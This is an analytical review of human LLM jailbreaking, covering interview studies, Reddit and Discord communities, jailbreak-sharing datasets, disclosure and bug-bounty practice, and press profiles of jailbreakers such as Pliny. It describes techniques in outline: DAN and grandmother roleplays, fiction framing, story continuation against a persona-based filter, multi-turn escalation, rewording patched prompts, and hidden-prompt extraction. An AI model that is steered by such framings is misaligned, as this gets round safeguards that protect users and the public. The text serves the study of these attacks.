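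In an example from NVIDIA, a red teamer who senses that a model is about to refuse may back off or start a fresh chat with a slightly different approach. If the model seems close to complying, they keep pushing and vary the request a little each time. The red teamer probably couldn't write down a rule for telling these situations apart. P14 relied on "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Inie and colleagues conclude that the craft depends on tacit knowledge, and that reducing the craft to an automated process would lose part of it.

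Participants probably had some real skill of this kind, because chatbots reply within seconds and fast feedback helps build intuition. But the feedback is noisy, since the same prompt can get a refusal one minute and an answer the next. Someone who changes a word and then succeeds may credit the word when they were just lucky, and that mistaken belief would feel the same to them as expertise.

Most participants had no organised system for tracking their prompts or results. P01 described his as "kind of a jumbled mess", spread across his memory and various documents. P13 kept notes in several apps and wished for more discipline. P06 was an exception and scored models in a spreadsheet. Many of the others thought they should have a system. Without one, people tend to remember a success and forget the failures before it, which makes any method look better than it is.

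### How they knew it had worked

Participants judged success differently depending on why they were jailbreaking. Inie and colleagues report that professionals looked for "failure modes", meaning particular ways a model goes wrong, while hobbyists often just wanted the model to obey.

Participants could often tell whether an attack had worked by reading the reply, but the reply alone was not enough when they were trying to extract hidden text. Applications usually give the model instructions that the user can't see, and a model asked to reveal them may produce a plausible fake. Some participants therefore wrote the hidden instructions themselves. P26 gave a model a final answer, ordered it never to reveal that answer, and then attacked it. Because he knew the answer, he could tell a real leak from a fake. He could also change the instructions to see how much each one affected the model's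 replies.

This was a proper test, and it required some technical knowledge. People playing more casually had flexible standards for success. P13 had asked for a fight scene, got hugs, and was delighted. Such flexibility makes failures hard to count, and no participant doubted that attacks would go on succeeding. Repetition is the only way to find out whether a method worked for the reason its inventor gives, though NVIDIA fairly argues that repeatability "is not interesting" when the aim is to discover new weaknesses.

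### True, or merely useful?

Participants' explanations of their methods can't all be literally true, but P14, P10 and P19 all got results. P14 imagined writing directions for a diligent person with perhaps a high school education who wasn't allowed to ask questions. P10 thought the model attached itself to a context, so changing the context would bring in different priorities. P19 explained his method in terms of potions.

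Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thought Rahimi's complaint about alchemy was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that throughout the history of technology, working artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. By that standard, a false explanation is worth keeping as long as it goes on suggesting prompts that work. We can still check whether these explanations are true, and recent experiments bear on two of them.

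P14 claimed that formal wording gets better answers. He capitalised everything correctly and avoided spelling errors because "those sorts of things do actually matter". He said this might be because models learn from internet text, where bad questions tend to get bad answers.

The largest recent test found that writing style had almost no effect on diagnostic accuracy. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, took 400 real hospital cases and had each one rewritten in six styles, from colloquial fragments to precise medical prose, without changing the facts. The five strongest models each diagnosed every version three times, and each model's accuracy varied by less than three percentage points between styles. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored between 97.9% and 99.1% on the Chinese versions. Scores that high leave little room for good writing to help, but GPT-6.2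 Sol had more room to improve and still varied only between 91.3% and 94.0%.

A smaller test shows how easily a pattern can appear by accident. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) put 70 questions to an AI system at different levels of formality. The most formal questions scored worst, the opposite of what P14 would predict. But nine of the runs had failed for reasons unrelated to phrasing, and after removing them, the researchers found no strong evidence that formality mattered. A hobbyist without records could not have noticed those failures.

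Spelling and grammar may matter a little more. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes an experiment that added realistic errors to translation prompts for six models. The errors often didn't make the translation worse, but they made the models worse at following instructions, so a program might not be able to read the output easily. The choice of the original prompt mattered more than most of the errors. Tidying up a message doesn't reliably help. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had an AI restyle messages from chatbot users to resemble the more polished ones that people send to human agents. A small model trained on the polished kind then became worse at recognising what the users wanted, with a relative drop of 1.9%.

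Studies of tone also give little support to P22's use of servile language. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, put 50 questions to ChatGPT-4o in five tones and found that accuracy rose from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, a difference of about two questions. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tried three models on more than 1,400 questions and found that rudeness, if anything, did slight harm. The effect was statistically significant only in some humanities subjects and mostly disappeared when they combined the results. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing servility itself. ChatGPT-4o averaged 88.6% with sycophantic prompts, 88.5% with very polite ones and 88.7% with merely polite ones.

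In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026) compared 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses and concluded that the effects of politeness depend on the language and the model, so there may be no general rule.

As general advice for today's models, P14's claim looks mostly wrong. It may have been right when he made it, since he was using GPT-3 and none of these experiments included a model that old. The experiments also measured correct answers to ordinary questions, which is what P14 was talking about, but not whether formal wording gets past a refusal. Wording can clearly affect refusals, as it did in OpenAI's pyrotechnics example. It may also matter in conversation. Xia notes that an earlier study found that patients' way of speaking changed an AI's advice, but in that study the AI was interviewing them, so their style could affect what it asked next.

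Xia's data also suggest how a false belief about style could persist. The models tended to repeat the patient's own words, so a simple keyword count made some styles appear to lose information even though the content was the same. Someone who writes like a professor may likewise get replies that sound like a professor and mistake the tone for quality.

The other claim is that a model follows the logic of a story. P17's example was a security check in which a model played Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, and decided which prompts were safe to let through. Attackers got past it by adding to the story that Yudkowsky had died of a heart attack. P17 said that to a language model, the check was "nothing more than a narrative that it continued".

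The evidence here is thinner but more favourable. *Voices Across Registers* (2026) reports that fiction-style wording was a stronger predictor of whether models complied with forbidden requests than prompt length was. P17 would expect this, but it doesn't show that the plot causes models to comply. Safety training may simply include fewer examples written like fiction, which would make models less likely to refuse such prompts whatever the plot. P17's explanation is useful either way, because fiction would help in both cases.

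### What they expected to last

Participants saw methods stop working from week to week while the interviews were still going on. The researchers call prompts "fragile" for this reason, and they observe that techniques often go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them. P28, for example, had heard that the classic version of prompt injection didn't seem to work at all against a model from the AI company Anthropic, and he was surprised that it might last less than a year. The classic wording did go out of date, but prompt injection as a strategy was still an unsolved problem for OpenAI in late 2025.

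Participants disagreed about how jailbreaking would develop. P17 thought people would eventually abandon English and write very precise instructions that confuse the model in unforeseeable ways. P28 expected attacks that exploit "inherent ambiguities in appropriateness of responses" to last longest, because it is harder to train a model to handle an unclear case than to ignore a blunt command. This forecast favours rhetoric, possible worlds and fictionalizing over most of the language family, and Inie and colleagues similarly read it as favouring dialogue over direct hijacking.

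Later work mostly supports P28. Inie and colleagues cite a 2024 project that used persuasion techniques from the social sciences to build an automatic jailbreaking tool, which outperformed algorithm-based methods. In 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still listed rewording a request and splitting it into smaller steps among the ways users got past safeguards. OpenAI's pyrotechnics example also depended on ambiguity about what the user wanted, a problem the company has since tried to avoid by judging the answer instead of the user's intent.

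## Reddit, Discord and prompt websites: how jailbreakers share what they find

Jailbreakers, even the professionals whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, learn many of their tricks from other people's posts. One red team had worked on older AI systems that output a number. A member said that when the team switched to models that write text, it went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

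Sharing jailbreaks also affects people who never write one. A public post can warn people who rely on a model and show the developer what to block, but it can just as easily help someone do harm. Whether sharing does more good than harm depends partly on where people post and what they expect of each other.

### Credit, improv and screenshots

P19 described the scene as "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter" who kept ending up in the same group chats. Somebody would post something weird, and the others would adopt the idea or bounce their own ideas off it. He compared this to improv theatre. A dozen was surely too low, since the researchers interviewed 28 people, and participants also mentioned Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. Professional red teamers from different employers shared an invitation-only Slack.

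When people build on each other's ideas like this, it soon becomes hard to say who invented what. Participants still took care over credit. P10 had written a blog post full of jailbreaks and worried that the interviewers thought he had invented them. He told them that most of the examples came from other people and he had only collected and analysed them. His correction is better evidence that jailbreakers respect each other's work than a general statement would be, because he was turning down credit he could easily have kept.

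Collections like his were useful because most people shared jailbreaks as screenshots scattered across the internet, and there was no public standard for storing or describing them. A screenshot is also a poor record of an experiment. P16 complained about people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and announce that the model is "12% toxic". Someone who sees only a screenshot has even less information, because it shows one of the 12 toxic replies and none of the other 88.

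Hardly anyone seems to have objected to jailbreakers publishing what they found. Only P10 recalled any negative feedback, and only once, from somebody who thought he was turning jailbreaking into "a new passion" and wished he hadn't written the post. But Inie and colleagues recruited people who were prominent in public discussions at the time, so they would have had trouble finding anyone who had already stopped posting because of criticism.

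### Play on Reddit

Heuser and Vulpius (2026), in *‘Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again’*, observed much bigger and more casual groups. Their article appeared in the journal *Convergence* in February 2026, but it describes the early months of the generative AI boom. The title refers to a famous jailbreak in which users asked ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about her time at a napalm factory. Inie and colleagues classify it as distraction, a way of slipping a request past the safeguards. It is also a joke that other people can easily adapt.

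The two researchers carried out an online ethnography of r/chatgpt and r/midjourney, the dominant Reddit forums for ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. They interpreted what they saw using domestication theory, which Roger Silverstone and Eric Hirsch set out in 1992 to explain how people make a new technology their own. Its classic cases are household objects such as the television, which becomes part of home life as a family decides where to put it, who chooses the programme and whether it stays on during dinner. Chatbot users also have to fit an unfamiliar technology into their lives, but on Reddit they do it in public and with strangers.

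Heuser and Vulpius identify three forms of this domestication, which are jailbreaking, roleplaying (giving the chatbot a character to play) and playing "what if" (asking it to imagine something that never happened). They treat all three as ordinary ways in which early users got to know the technology. The forms overlap, since the grandmother trick is both a jailbreak and a roleplay. *Do Anything Now*, the large study of jailbreak prompts, supports this grouping. It mapped prompts by meaning and found most jailbreaks close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which asked ChatGPT to play a character.

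The article's main claim is that purposeless play drives collaboration. Users post something silly, others respond with variations, new genres emerge, and people come to understand the technology along the way. They learn about the chatbot by making things with it, so generative AI is both what they are domesticating and the tool they use to do it.

The word "drives" is stronger than observation can support. The researchers saw play and collaboration together on forums that people visit to interact, so they couldn't see anyone who played alone, or who jailbroke a chatbot for a practical reason and kept quiet about it. It is also hard to tell someone's purpose from a post. A joke about napalm may look aimless when the poster wants upvotes, and some of the 28 interviewees admitted that they liked the attention. A safer conclusion is that fun is enough to get people learning from each other,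 even without a shared project.

Balducci and Ugolini (2026), in *Prompt together*, observed r/PromptEngineering on Reddit and the Learn AI Together server on Discord, where members help each other write better prompts, mostly for work and technical projects. Neither is a jailbreaking group, which makes them a useful comparison. The researchers read the discussions without taking part and downloaded 3,860 Reddit threads and comments and 12,942 Discord messages from early 2026. They then used software to find common words and topics, and picked out posts to read closely.

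One user spent 90 minutes on a reusable prompt template, gave it away, then spent a day revising it in response to feedback and published a second version. Another user, in an argument over unwanted comments, asked, "If people don't want feedback on prompting, what is this space for anyway?" Balducci and Ugolini take this remark to express the group's basic norm. They may be right, although the argument suggests that at least one member disagreed.

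Their reading is sometimes too optimistic. They describe the template as the product of 1,200 contributions from the community, but its author mentioned "1.2k+ shares", and people who share a post haven't necessarily improved it. They also describe the collaboration as free, for now, of real capitalist interests, yet two of the four Reddit users they quote were developing products, and one offered to tell readers more about the product. The Discord half of the study has little to do with prompts, since only seven messages came from the server's channel for learning prompting. Still, the Reddit posts show that people swap and improve prompts without much play, so playfulness can't be the only reason jailbreakers collaborate.

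### Counting shared jailbreaks

*Do Anything Now* provides data that neither ethnography can on how many people were sharing jailbreaks and how much each of them contributed, at least for the first year. It gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from users' own labels, such as a "jailbreak" tag. To check these labels, three people independently classified 400 of the prompts, and they almost always agreed.

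| Platform | Where the researchers looked | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Three forums, including r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 425 |
| Discord | Six chat servers, which people join through an invitation link | 469 |
| Prompt websites | FlowGPT, AIPRM and JailbreakChat | 509 |
| Existing datasets | Two public collections | 2 |

Alex Albert, the student with the newsletter, ran a site called JailbreakChat. According to the Metz story carried by Fortune (2023), visitors could add their own jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. This made the site much more like a shared record than a collection of screenshots. It stopped updating after May 2023.

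The researchers report that jailbreak sharing shifted from Reddit and Discord to prompt websites. Until August 2023, the two platforms together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. The researchers think users had begun to release jailbreaks packaged with a model as a kind of service, and to advertise them on Reddit and Discord.

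But this "shift to websites" is a shift to one website, FlowGPT. The prompts from JailbreakChat end in May 2023 and those from AIPRM in June, so by September FlowGPT was the only one of the three still supplying any. The prompts from one Discord server also end in April, and those from two others end in September, just as the shift happened. Their members may have given up or moved to FlowGPT, but they may equally have moved to a Discord server that the researchers weren't watching. The figures are good evidence that FlowGPT became popular, but weaker evidence that hobbyists abandoned chat groups.

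*PrompTrend* (2025) tracked new jailbreaks across several platforms and first detected 42.9% of them on Discord. Some of those may have started in private messages, where nobody could track them, but Discord was clearly still a busy place for trying out new material.

### The many who posted once and the few who kept going

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in the first-year data, 632 shared exactly one. *Do Anything Now* infers that most sharers were amateurs. That is probably right, but the number alone doesn't prove it, because professionals can also post only once. It also doesn't show how long people kept jailbreaking, since an amateur who posts once may continue for a year. The count leaves out the people who wrote the 79 prompts on JailbreakChat, because the researchers had no account data for that site.

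At the other extreme, the 28 accounts that kept posting for more than 100 days averaged nine prompts each, or about 250 in total. If few were duplicates, under 4% of the accounts produced nearly a fifth of the collection. The most productive account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Its owner discussed strategy with other users and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. On another server, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks the researchers collected there.

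P19's description of a handful of very active people was still partly true a year later, although the crowd around them had grown. Casual visitors mattered too, because they tried the prompts and reported back. The comments under a shared jailbreak were often about whether it worked.

The paper also reports "131 jailbreak communities". These are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people, and the people who shared the prompts in a cluster may never have been in contact. For each pair of prompts, the researchers counted how many single-character edits would turn one text into the other, converted this into a similarity score and linked the pair if the score was above 0.5. A standard algorithm then looked for sets of prompts with many links among them, which are called communities in network analysis. About nine in ten of these communities contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average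 only two accounts had shared them.

The clusters still help trace how a text spreads. The best-known one contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. Its first example in the data appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and about a month later variants were appearing on other Reddit forums and on Discord. Prompts usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. The larger clusters involved an average of 24 accounts and lasted about 208 days, compared with 42 days for the small ones. These patterns fit the comparison with improv, although similar wording can't show whether someone was playing with an idea or just pasting it.

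### What happens to a jailbreak after publication

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, report it privately to the developer or keep it secret. Publishing teaches others about the model but also gives them the method, and the developer may then block it. How much these effects matter depends on how well published jailbreaks work and for how long.

*Do Anything Now* tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest clusters. Five of them got answers to more than 95% of forbidden questions from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The researchers ran these tests on versions of the two models that OpenAI had frozen in March 2023, so the results can't show how well the prompts would have worked after later fixes.

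They also tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, where 39 of the 55 prompts now had success rates below 10%. When the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from about 48% to 86%. OpenAI had evidently added a safeguard that detected familiar wording better than the idea behind it, and public posts would have been the easiest place to find that wording. Publishing a jailbreak therefore does seem to shorten the time it works, but a hobbyist who understands the idea can often get it working again by rewriting a few sentences.

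Most jailbreaks that people post are also much weaker than those five. In *PrompTrend*'s tests, jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub, a code-sharing site, 1.3%. The gap isn't surprising, because *PrompTrend* tested its prompts on later models and the 2023 tests used the most widely copied prompts. A typical forum post is of very little use to a would-be criminal, though a popular and effective prompt can help them a good deal, at least until the developer blocks it.

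### Publish, report or keep quiet

P10 wanted the public to see the safeguards fail, and P13 wanted to warn programmers, so a private email to OpenAI would not have helped either of them. Public examples also let outsiders check a company's claims about its safeguards.

Private reports can also go unanswered. *Do Anything Now* describes sending its findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and the website FlowGPT. When the paper was submitted, only LMSYS, which makes the Vicuna model, had acknowledged the report, although FlowGPT's security team was investigating. An anonymous Reddit user can't expect much if academics with a dataset of this size struggle to get a reply. The paper also commits to sharing its data, on the grounds that raising awareness matters more than the risk of misuse.

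The usual compromise in computer security is to tell the maker first, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish. Anthropic asks for private reports with enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem. This works well for a specific flaw, but a jailbreak often exploits a general weakness, and blocking one wording does not stop someone from rewording the prompt. P13 described prompt injection as "currently unfixable", and if no fix is coming, there is little reason to wait for one before publishing.

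When OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it offered to pay for certain prompt injections, including those that hijack another user's AI agent at least half the time. It excluded jailbreaks, giving as examples those that produce rude language or information that anyone can easily find with a search engine. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them. Most of what hobbyists do for fun therefore earns no money under this programme, but posting it online gets them some appreciation.

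Developers will pay for jailbreaks involving the most dangerous material, but they want secrecy. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It pays for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many different forbidden requests. Participants must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. An earlier programme, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system. Anthropic was especially interested in jailbreaks that could help people misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes.

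Keeping the exact prompt secret is easy to justify here, because the public can learn that the safeguards failed without seeing it, and a single reader with bad intentions could use it to do enormous damage. But secrecy may also let the company whose product failed control what everyone else hears about the failure. An agreement that let participants announce the failure but not the method would keep most of the safety benefit while leaving the public better informed.

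Some hobbyists keep their jailbreaks secret for the less noble reason that they want them to keep working. *Do Anything Now* found Discord users who explicitly asked others not to repost prompts on public platforms, where someone might detect them. This contrasts with the open sharing that Inie and colleagues described. One cluster of prompts that started on Discord did eventually spread, but it took 109 days to reach the prompt websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

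Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) make a more general case for caution in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They started with 2.2 million conversations, including some from hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, and compared jailbreak attempts with normal chats on measures such as length, vocabulary and how compressible the text was. The differences were mostly negligible. They conclude that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity. If so, academics who publish more sophisticated attacks could give those users methods they would never have come up with themselves.

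The data support this less well than the size of the study suggests. Creo and colleagues sorted conversations with software that detects toxic language. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's messages were toxic, and as a success if the replies were toxic too. This method would count swearing at a chatbot as an attempt, and could easily miss a politely worded jailbreak such as the request for grandmother's napalm story. A clever jailbreak can also be simply worded. *Do Anything Now* instead used prompts that their writers had labelled as jailbreaks, and found them 1.5 times as long as regular prompts.

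However, the argument about academics doesn't really depend on the complexity data. It only requires that some people can copy an attack they couldn't invent, which is plainly true. It applies best to powerful methods that are hard to discover and hard to block, and much less to a trick for getting a rude poem, which thousands of people could come up with and which hardly helps anyone do harm.

Whether a jailbreaker should publish a method therefore depends mostly on what it can get a chatbot to produce. Publishing seems fine when the output is harmless or easy to find elsewhere, and it lets the community enjoy the method and learn from it. When a method reliably produces something dangerous, the finder should report it privately and not publish the wording. In the many cases in between, hobbyists have to guess how strangers might use the method, usually without guidance from the developer.

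### Friendly forums with harmful aims

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reason to doubt that open, generous communities are harmless. It studies forums where people use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Its data consist of 282,154 comments from the message board 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025.

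Little of this was jailbreaking, because members mostly used software built or adapted for the purpose and often had no safeguards to get past. The comparison is relevant because of how members treated each other. Some members, whom the researchers call "educators", shared what they knew, answered newcomers' questions, helped them when something went wrong and followed up afterwards. Medeiros and colleagues link these educators to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer became an active creator of such images.

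This percentage shows only a correlation. The keenest newcomers probably asked the most questions, and they might have persisted without help. About 4% of the 4chan comments came from users with a name, so the researchers could follow very few individuals over time. Whatever the exact number, patient, unpaid teaching helped keep these forums going.

Members of such a forum treat each other much like members of r/PromptEngineering do, and both have people who give away their work and help beginners. The forums differ in how they affect people outside the group. Nobody was worse off when Willison's readers talked ChatGPT into listing crimes, but every success on the image forums had a victim. Many members of the image forums knew about the relevant laws and weren't concerned about them, so ignorance can't explain their behaviour.

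Crediting others, helping newcomers and having fun together are signs that a group works well, but a group can work well toward terrible ends. These forums therefore weaken an argument that could be drawn from both the interview study and the ethnographies, that such behavior is a sign of good intentions. We can't tell from the forums how many hobbyist jailbreakers mean harm.

### The end of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

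Sometimes one forum contains both kinds of sharing. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in 2023, when *Do Anything Now* collected its data. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site.

A few days later, The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported on an investigation by the magazine *WIRED* into a Reddit forum, apparently the same one. Users had been trading methods for getting Google's Gemini to alter the clothing in photos. In one exchange that *WIRED* verified, someone posted a picture of a woman and asked others to undress her, and another user posted a fake image. Reddit removed both after *WIRED* contacted it, and said it had banned the forum.

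It isn't clear whether Reddit objected to the images or to jailbreaking as such. Its spokesperson cited the rule against sharing intimate images without consent, but the notice on the banned forum cited Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. PiunikaWeb suspected a coordinated effort by the big platforms, because X (formerly Twitter) was about to change its terms as well. From 15 January 2026, X would forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at overriding safety controls, and could close the accounts of people who broke the rule. Similar timing is weak evidence of coordination, though, and Reddit had its own reason to act.

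The two platforms where hobbyists had posted most openly in 2022 became riskier for them. A ban on the whole forum also applied equally to members who wanted a silly poem and members who wanted a fake nude. Many members moved to Discord, and PiunikaWeb reported that servers there were filling up with former Reddit users. The move probably means fewer people come across jailbreaks by accident. It also makes it harder for developers to learn from the remaining jailbreakers, and anyone who wants to repeat Heuser and Vulpius's study with them will need an invitation to their servers.

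## Press interviews with individual jailbreakers: status, paid work and emotional cost

Journalists identify jailbreakers by name or username, and their interviews show how someone gains a reputation and sometimes a job. Academic studies usually identify participants only by number, so readers can't follow one person's path from a first jailbreak onward. The press interviews cover only a handful of people, though, and journalists mostly chose them because they were good at jailbreaking.

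### Two Reddit users and a student

*Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, Pero's 2023 feature for the online magazine Inverse, includes interviews with two Reddit users. One, u/SessionGloomy, had written DAN Heavy, a new version of the DAN character. He answered by email and asked Pero to withhold his real name for professional reasons.

He said that jailbreaking had gone quiet and that he wanted to move it along and "join the leagues" of people who had created a DAN. He also called it entertainment for his downtime, "almost like a hobby, but not really", and a response to OpenAI's censorship. Inie and colleagues found the same mixture of motives across their 28 interviewees, many of whom mentioned social credit.

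DAN Heavy's instructions told ChatGPT to make up information where it would normally decline to answer. When ChatGPT played a Russian hacker, it produced nonsense that looked like malware. SessionGloomy thought the risks were manageable for now and worried more about what people would do with GPT-5.

The other interviewee was a 16-year-old in India who spent time on the ChatGPT subreddit and had devised his own jailbreaks. "It's just fun," he said. "I want to see what the results will be." Pero asked whether it bothered him that he could get ChatGPT to explain how to build a bomb. He thought it was fine for curious people to ask, but trailed off when he came to people who would build and use one. The distinction is sensible, but a jailbreak posted on Reddit works the same way for both groups.

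Alex Albert, the student who ran the website JailbreakChat, told Metz that he saw a refusal as a puzzle and that getting past it felt "like you just unlocked that next level" in a video game. He also had practical uses for jailbreaks. ChatGPT would imitate Ernest Hemingway without one, but Albert thought the jailbroken imitation came closer to Hemingway's concise style.

A prompt on Albert's site that made ChatGPT play an evil confidant seemed to work only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4. Unlike people who have beaten a level in most video games, the site's users therefore had a reason to try again with every new model.

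### Pliny the Prompter, later the Liberator

The best-known hobbyist of the following years goes by the pseudonym Pliny, after the Roman naturalist. He gave one of his fullest early accounts by direct message on X, for VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). He said he had never jailbroken anything before language models.

He told VentureBeat, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." He described himself as obsessively persistent and saw each new jailbreak as a personal victory over a company's researchers and resources. He also wanted to convince the public that guardrails are mostly futile, and he spoke of "liberating" the models.

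When asked about his skills, he listed creativity, pattern-watching, practice, broad knowledge and strong intuition. He got to know an unfamiliar model, for instance by seeing how it approached writing a poem.

Pliny put even more weight on intuition in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast episode for software engineers. He said he had started out "just prompting and shitposting" and that writing jailbreaks was still "99% intuition". He talked about forming a bond with a model until he could sense how it would process an input. P14 said something similar about snap judgments in the winter of 2022, so Pliny's account fits the idea that skilled jailbreakers rely on tacit knowledge. But he also publishes templates that strangers can use without such a bond, so at least some of what he knows can be written down.

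The episode's other guest, John V, took a more technical route into the field. He was working in prompt engineering and reading research on attacks against computer vision systems when he came across Pliny. The two shared research, took on some contracts together and became friends. Pliny favours a template that works on many requests, while John V described slower jailbreaks that develop over a conversation.

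Pliny's Discord server, BASI, began with a handful of Twitter friends who set each other challenges. By the end of 2025 it had 40,000 members, according to Latent Space.

### What the journalists checked

Pero did test a jailbreak himself, getting ChatGPT to describe how to build explosives, and published a video of it. This confirms that the safeguards failed, but not that the instructions would have worked. Chatbots can make up malware, so they can presumably make up chemistry too.

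VentureBeat printed its exchange with Pliny verbatim, so the interview reliably records what he wanted to say but is weak evidence that it was true. He said he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, which would be August 2023 at the earliest. But according to the article's introduction, he founded his jailbreaking community in May 2023. Unless he founded the community before he started jailbreaking, one of these dates must be wrong.

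The accounts also conflict over whether Pliny's methods lasted. The introduction says that OpenAI patched his GPT-4o jailbreak, while Pliny said that to his knowledge none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. He said that when people told him a prompt had stopped working, he could revive it by retrying a few times or changing a couple of words. Both accounts may be fair, because "patched" can mean that the published wording usually fails or that no variation of it ever succeeds. Neither account gives the success rate needed to judge how well OpenAI's fix worked.

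He also said that AI companies had contacted him and been "quite impressed". The article quotes no company on this.

The podcast was even friendlier. One host credited Pliny with jailbreaking GPT-5.1 in about a day, though he hedged with "I think." According to the episode's introduction, Pliny turned down Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge, but in the interview he describes getting about four levels into it.

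Developers sometimes dispute jailbreakers' claims. Bansal reports in a blog post, *Pliny the Liberator Claims Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak via Multi-Agent Prompting*, that Pliny claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions of Anthropic's new model and got it to respond on topics including bioweapons. Anthropic replied that his technique only coaxed the model into continuing a conversation and did not get past its core safety classifiers, the filters meant to catch the most dangerous material. The post is thin evidence, but the disagreement it describes is plausible, because someone can get a model to say things it shouldn't without getting anything a weapon-maker could use. The jailbreaker and the company then disagree about whether the jailbreak succeeded.

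The definition of a universal jailbreak can matter a lot. In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak by ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company said it had to disable both models for all customers. Willison noted at the time that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Mythos and called this one potentially "narrow". Pliny describes universal jailbreaks as his speciality, but readers learn very little from a profile that repeats the term without reporting how many kinds of request he tried.

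Pseudonyms make all of this harder to check. Jailbreakers may have good reasons to use them, since companies can close accounts and employers may disapprove. Pliny told VentureBeat that no company had banned him but that he'd had his "fair share of warnings". Still, someone known publicly only by a pseudonym could make up what they have done. Pliny was "the Prompter" in the first interview and "the Liberator" in the second, where he and John V had their voices disguised.

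The interviews are more trustworthy on motives that don't flatter the speaker. Pliny described publishing jailbreaks as a public service, a motive anyone would like to be credited with. Fewer people would invent a wish to join the leagues of DAN creators, or admit that they can't bear being told no. These admissions make it fairly safe to say that competition and recognition matter to some prominent hobbyists, but they don't show how much either matters to the 16-year-olds or to the large majority of accounts in the *Do Anything Now* data, which shared only one jailbreak.

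### How jailbreakers earn status

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it at 2:29 p.m. the same day. VentureBeat opened its article with these two times. Outsiders can easily verify this kind of achievement because both the launch and the post are timestamped.

Racing to be first makes the result less informative. Four hours is enough to find a prompt that works and take a screenshot, but hardly enough to find out how often it works or on which requests. Racing also favours people who already have a stock of old templates to modify. The winner may well be highly skilled, but speed is mostly evidence of preparation and persistence.

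Other forms of status depend on what people do with a jailbreak once it is public. Votes on JailbreakChat showed contributors how strangers rated their work. People who wrote a new version of DAN had their names attached to a famous series. Albert gained status by collecting jailbreaks, because people began bringing him ones they had found. One user sent him a prompt that could get GPT-4 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail.

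A following also creates expectations. Pliny said that when Anthropic launched its public challenge, people on Twitter called on him to try it. He was no longer choosing his puzzles entirely for himself, and a public failure would have hurt his reputation, a risk that an anonymous beginner doesn't face.

Besides the open Discord server, Pliny leads BT6, a hacker collective whose 28 members joined by invitation in two cohorts. Latent Space reports that the group vets people for skill and integrity. Outsiders can therefore infer from membership, but not from a large follower count, that respected jailbreakers will vouch for someone.

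John V complained that Anthropic had apparently just "discovered" attacks that build up over several messages, when he and Pliny had been using them for ages. The older interviews support him. P24 was already using one in the winter of 2022, escalating from a few paper clips to a planet full of them. Researchers can still deserve credit for measuring how often an attack works on several models, even when hobbyists had the idea first. They should then say where the idea came from, which is difficult if it circulated in chat groups and screenshots.

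### From hobby to paid work

Public jailbreaks can act as a portfolio. A company that wants someone to break its chatbot can learn more from what a person has already broken than from their degree. Pliny started with no jailbreaking experience, and within about a year he was doing contract work that included some red teaming. He didn't tell VentureBeat how much of his income came from it.

Developers had reasons to encourage jailbreakers like Albert. Metz reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared Albert's post in 2023 and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. Brockman added that he expected the stakes to rise a lot. The public was testing OpenAI's models for free, and paying the best testers was an obvious next step.

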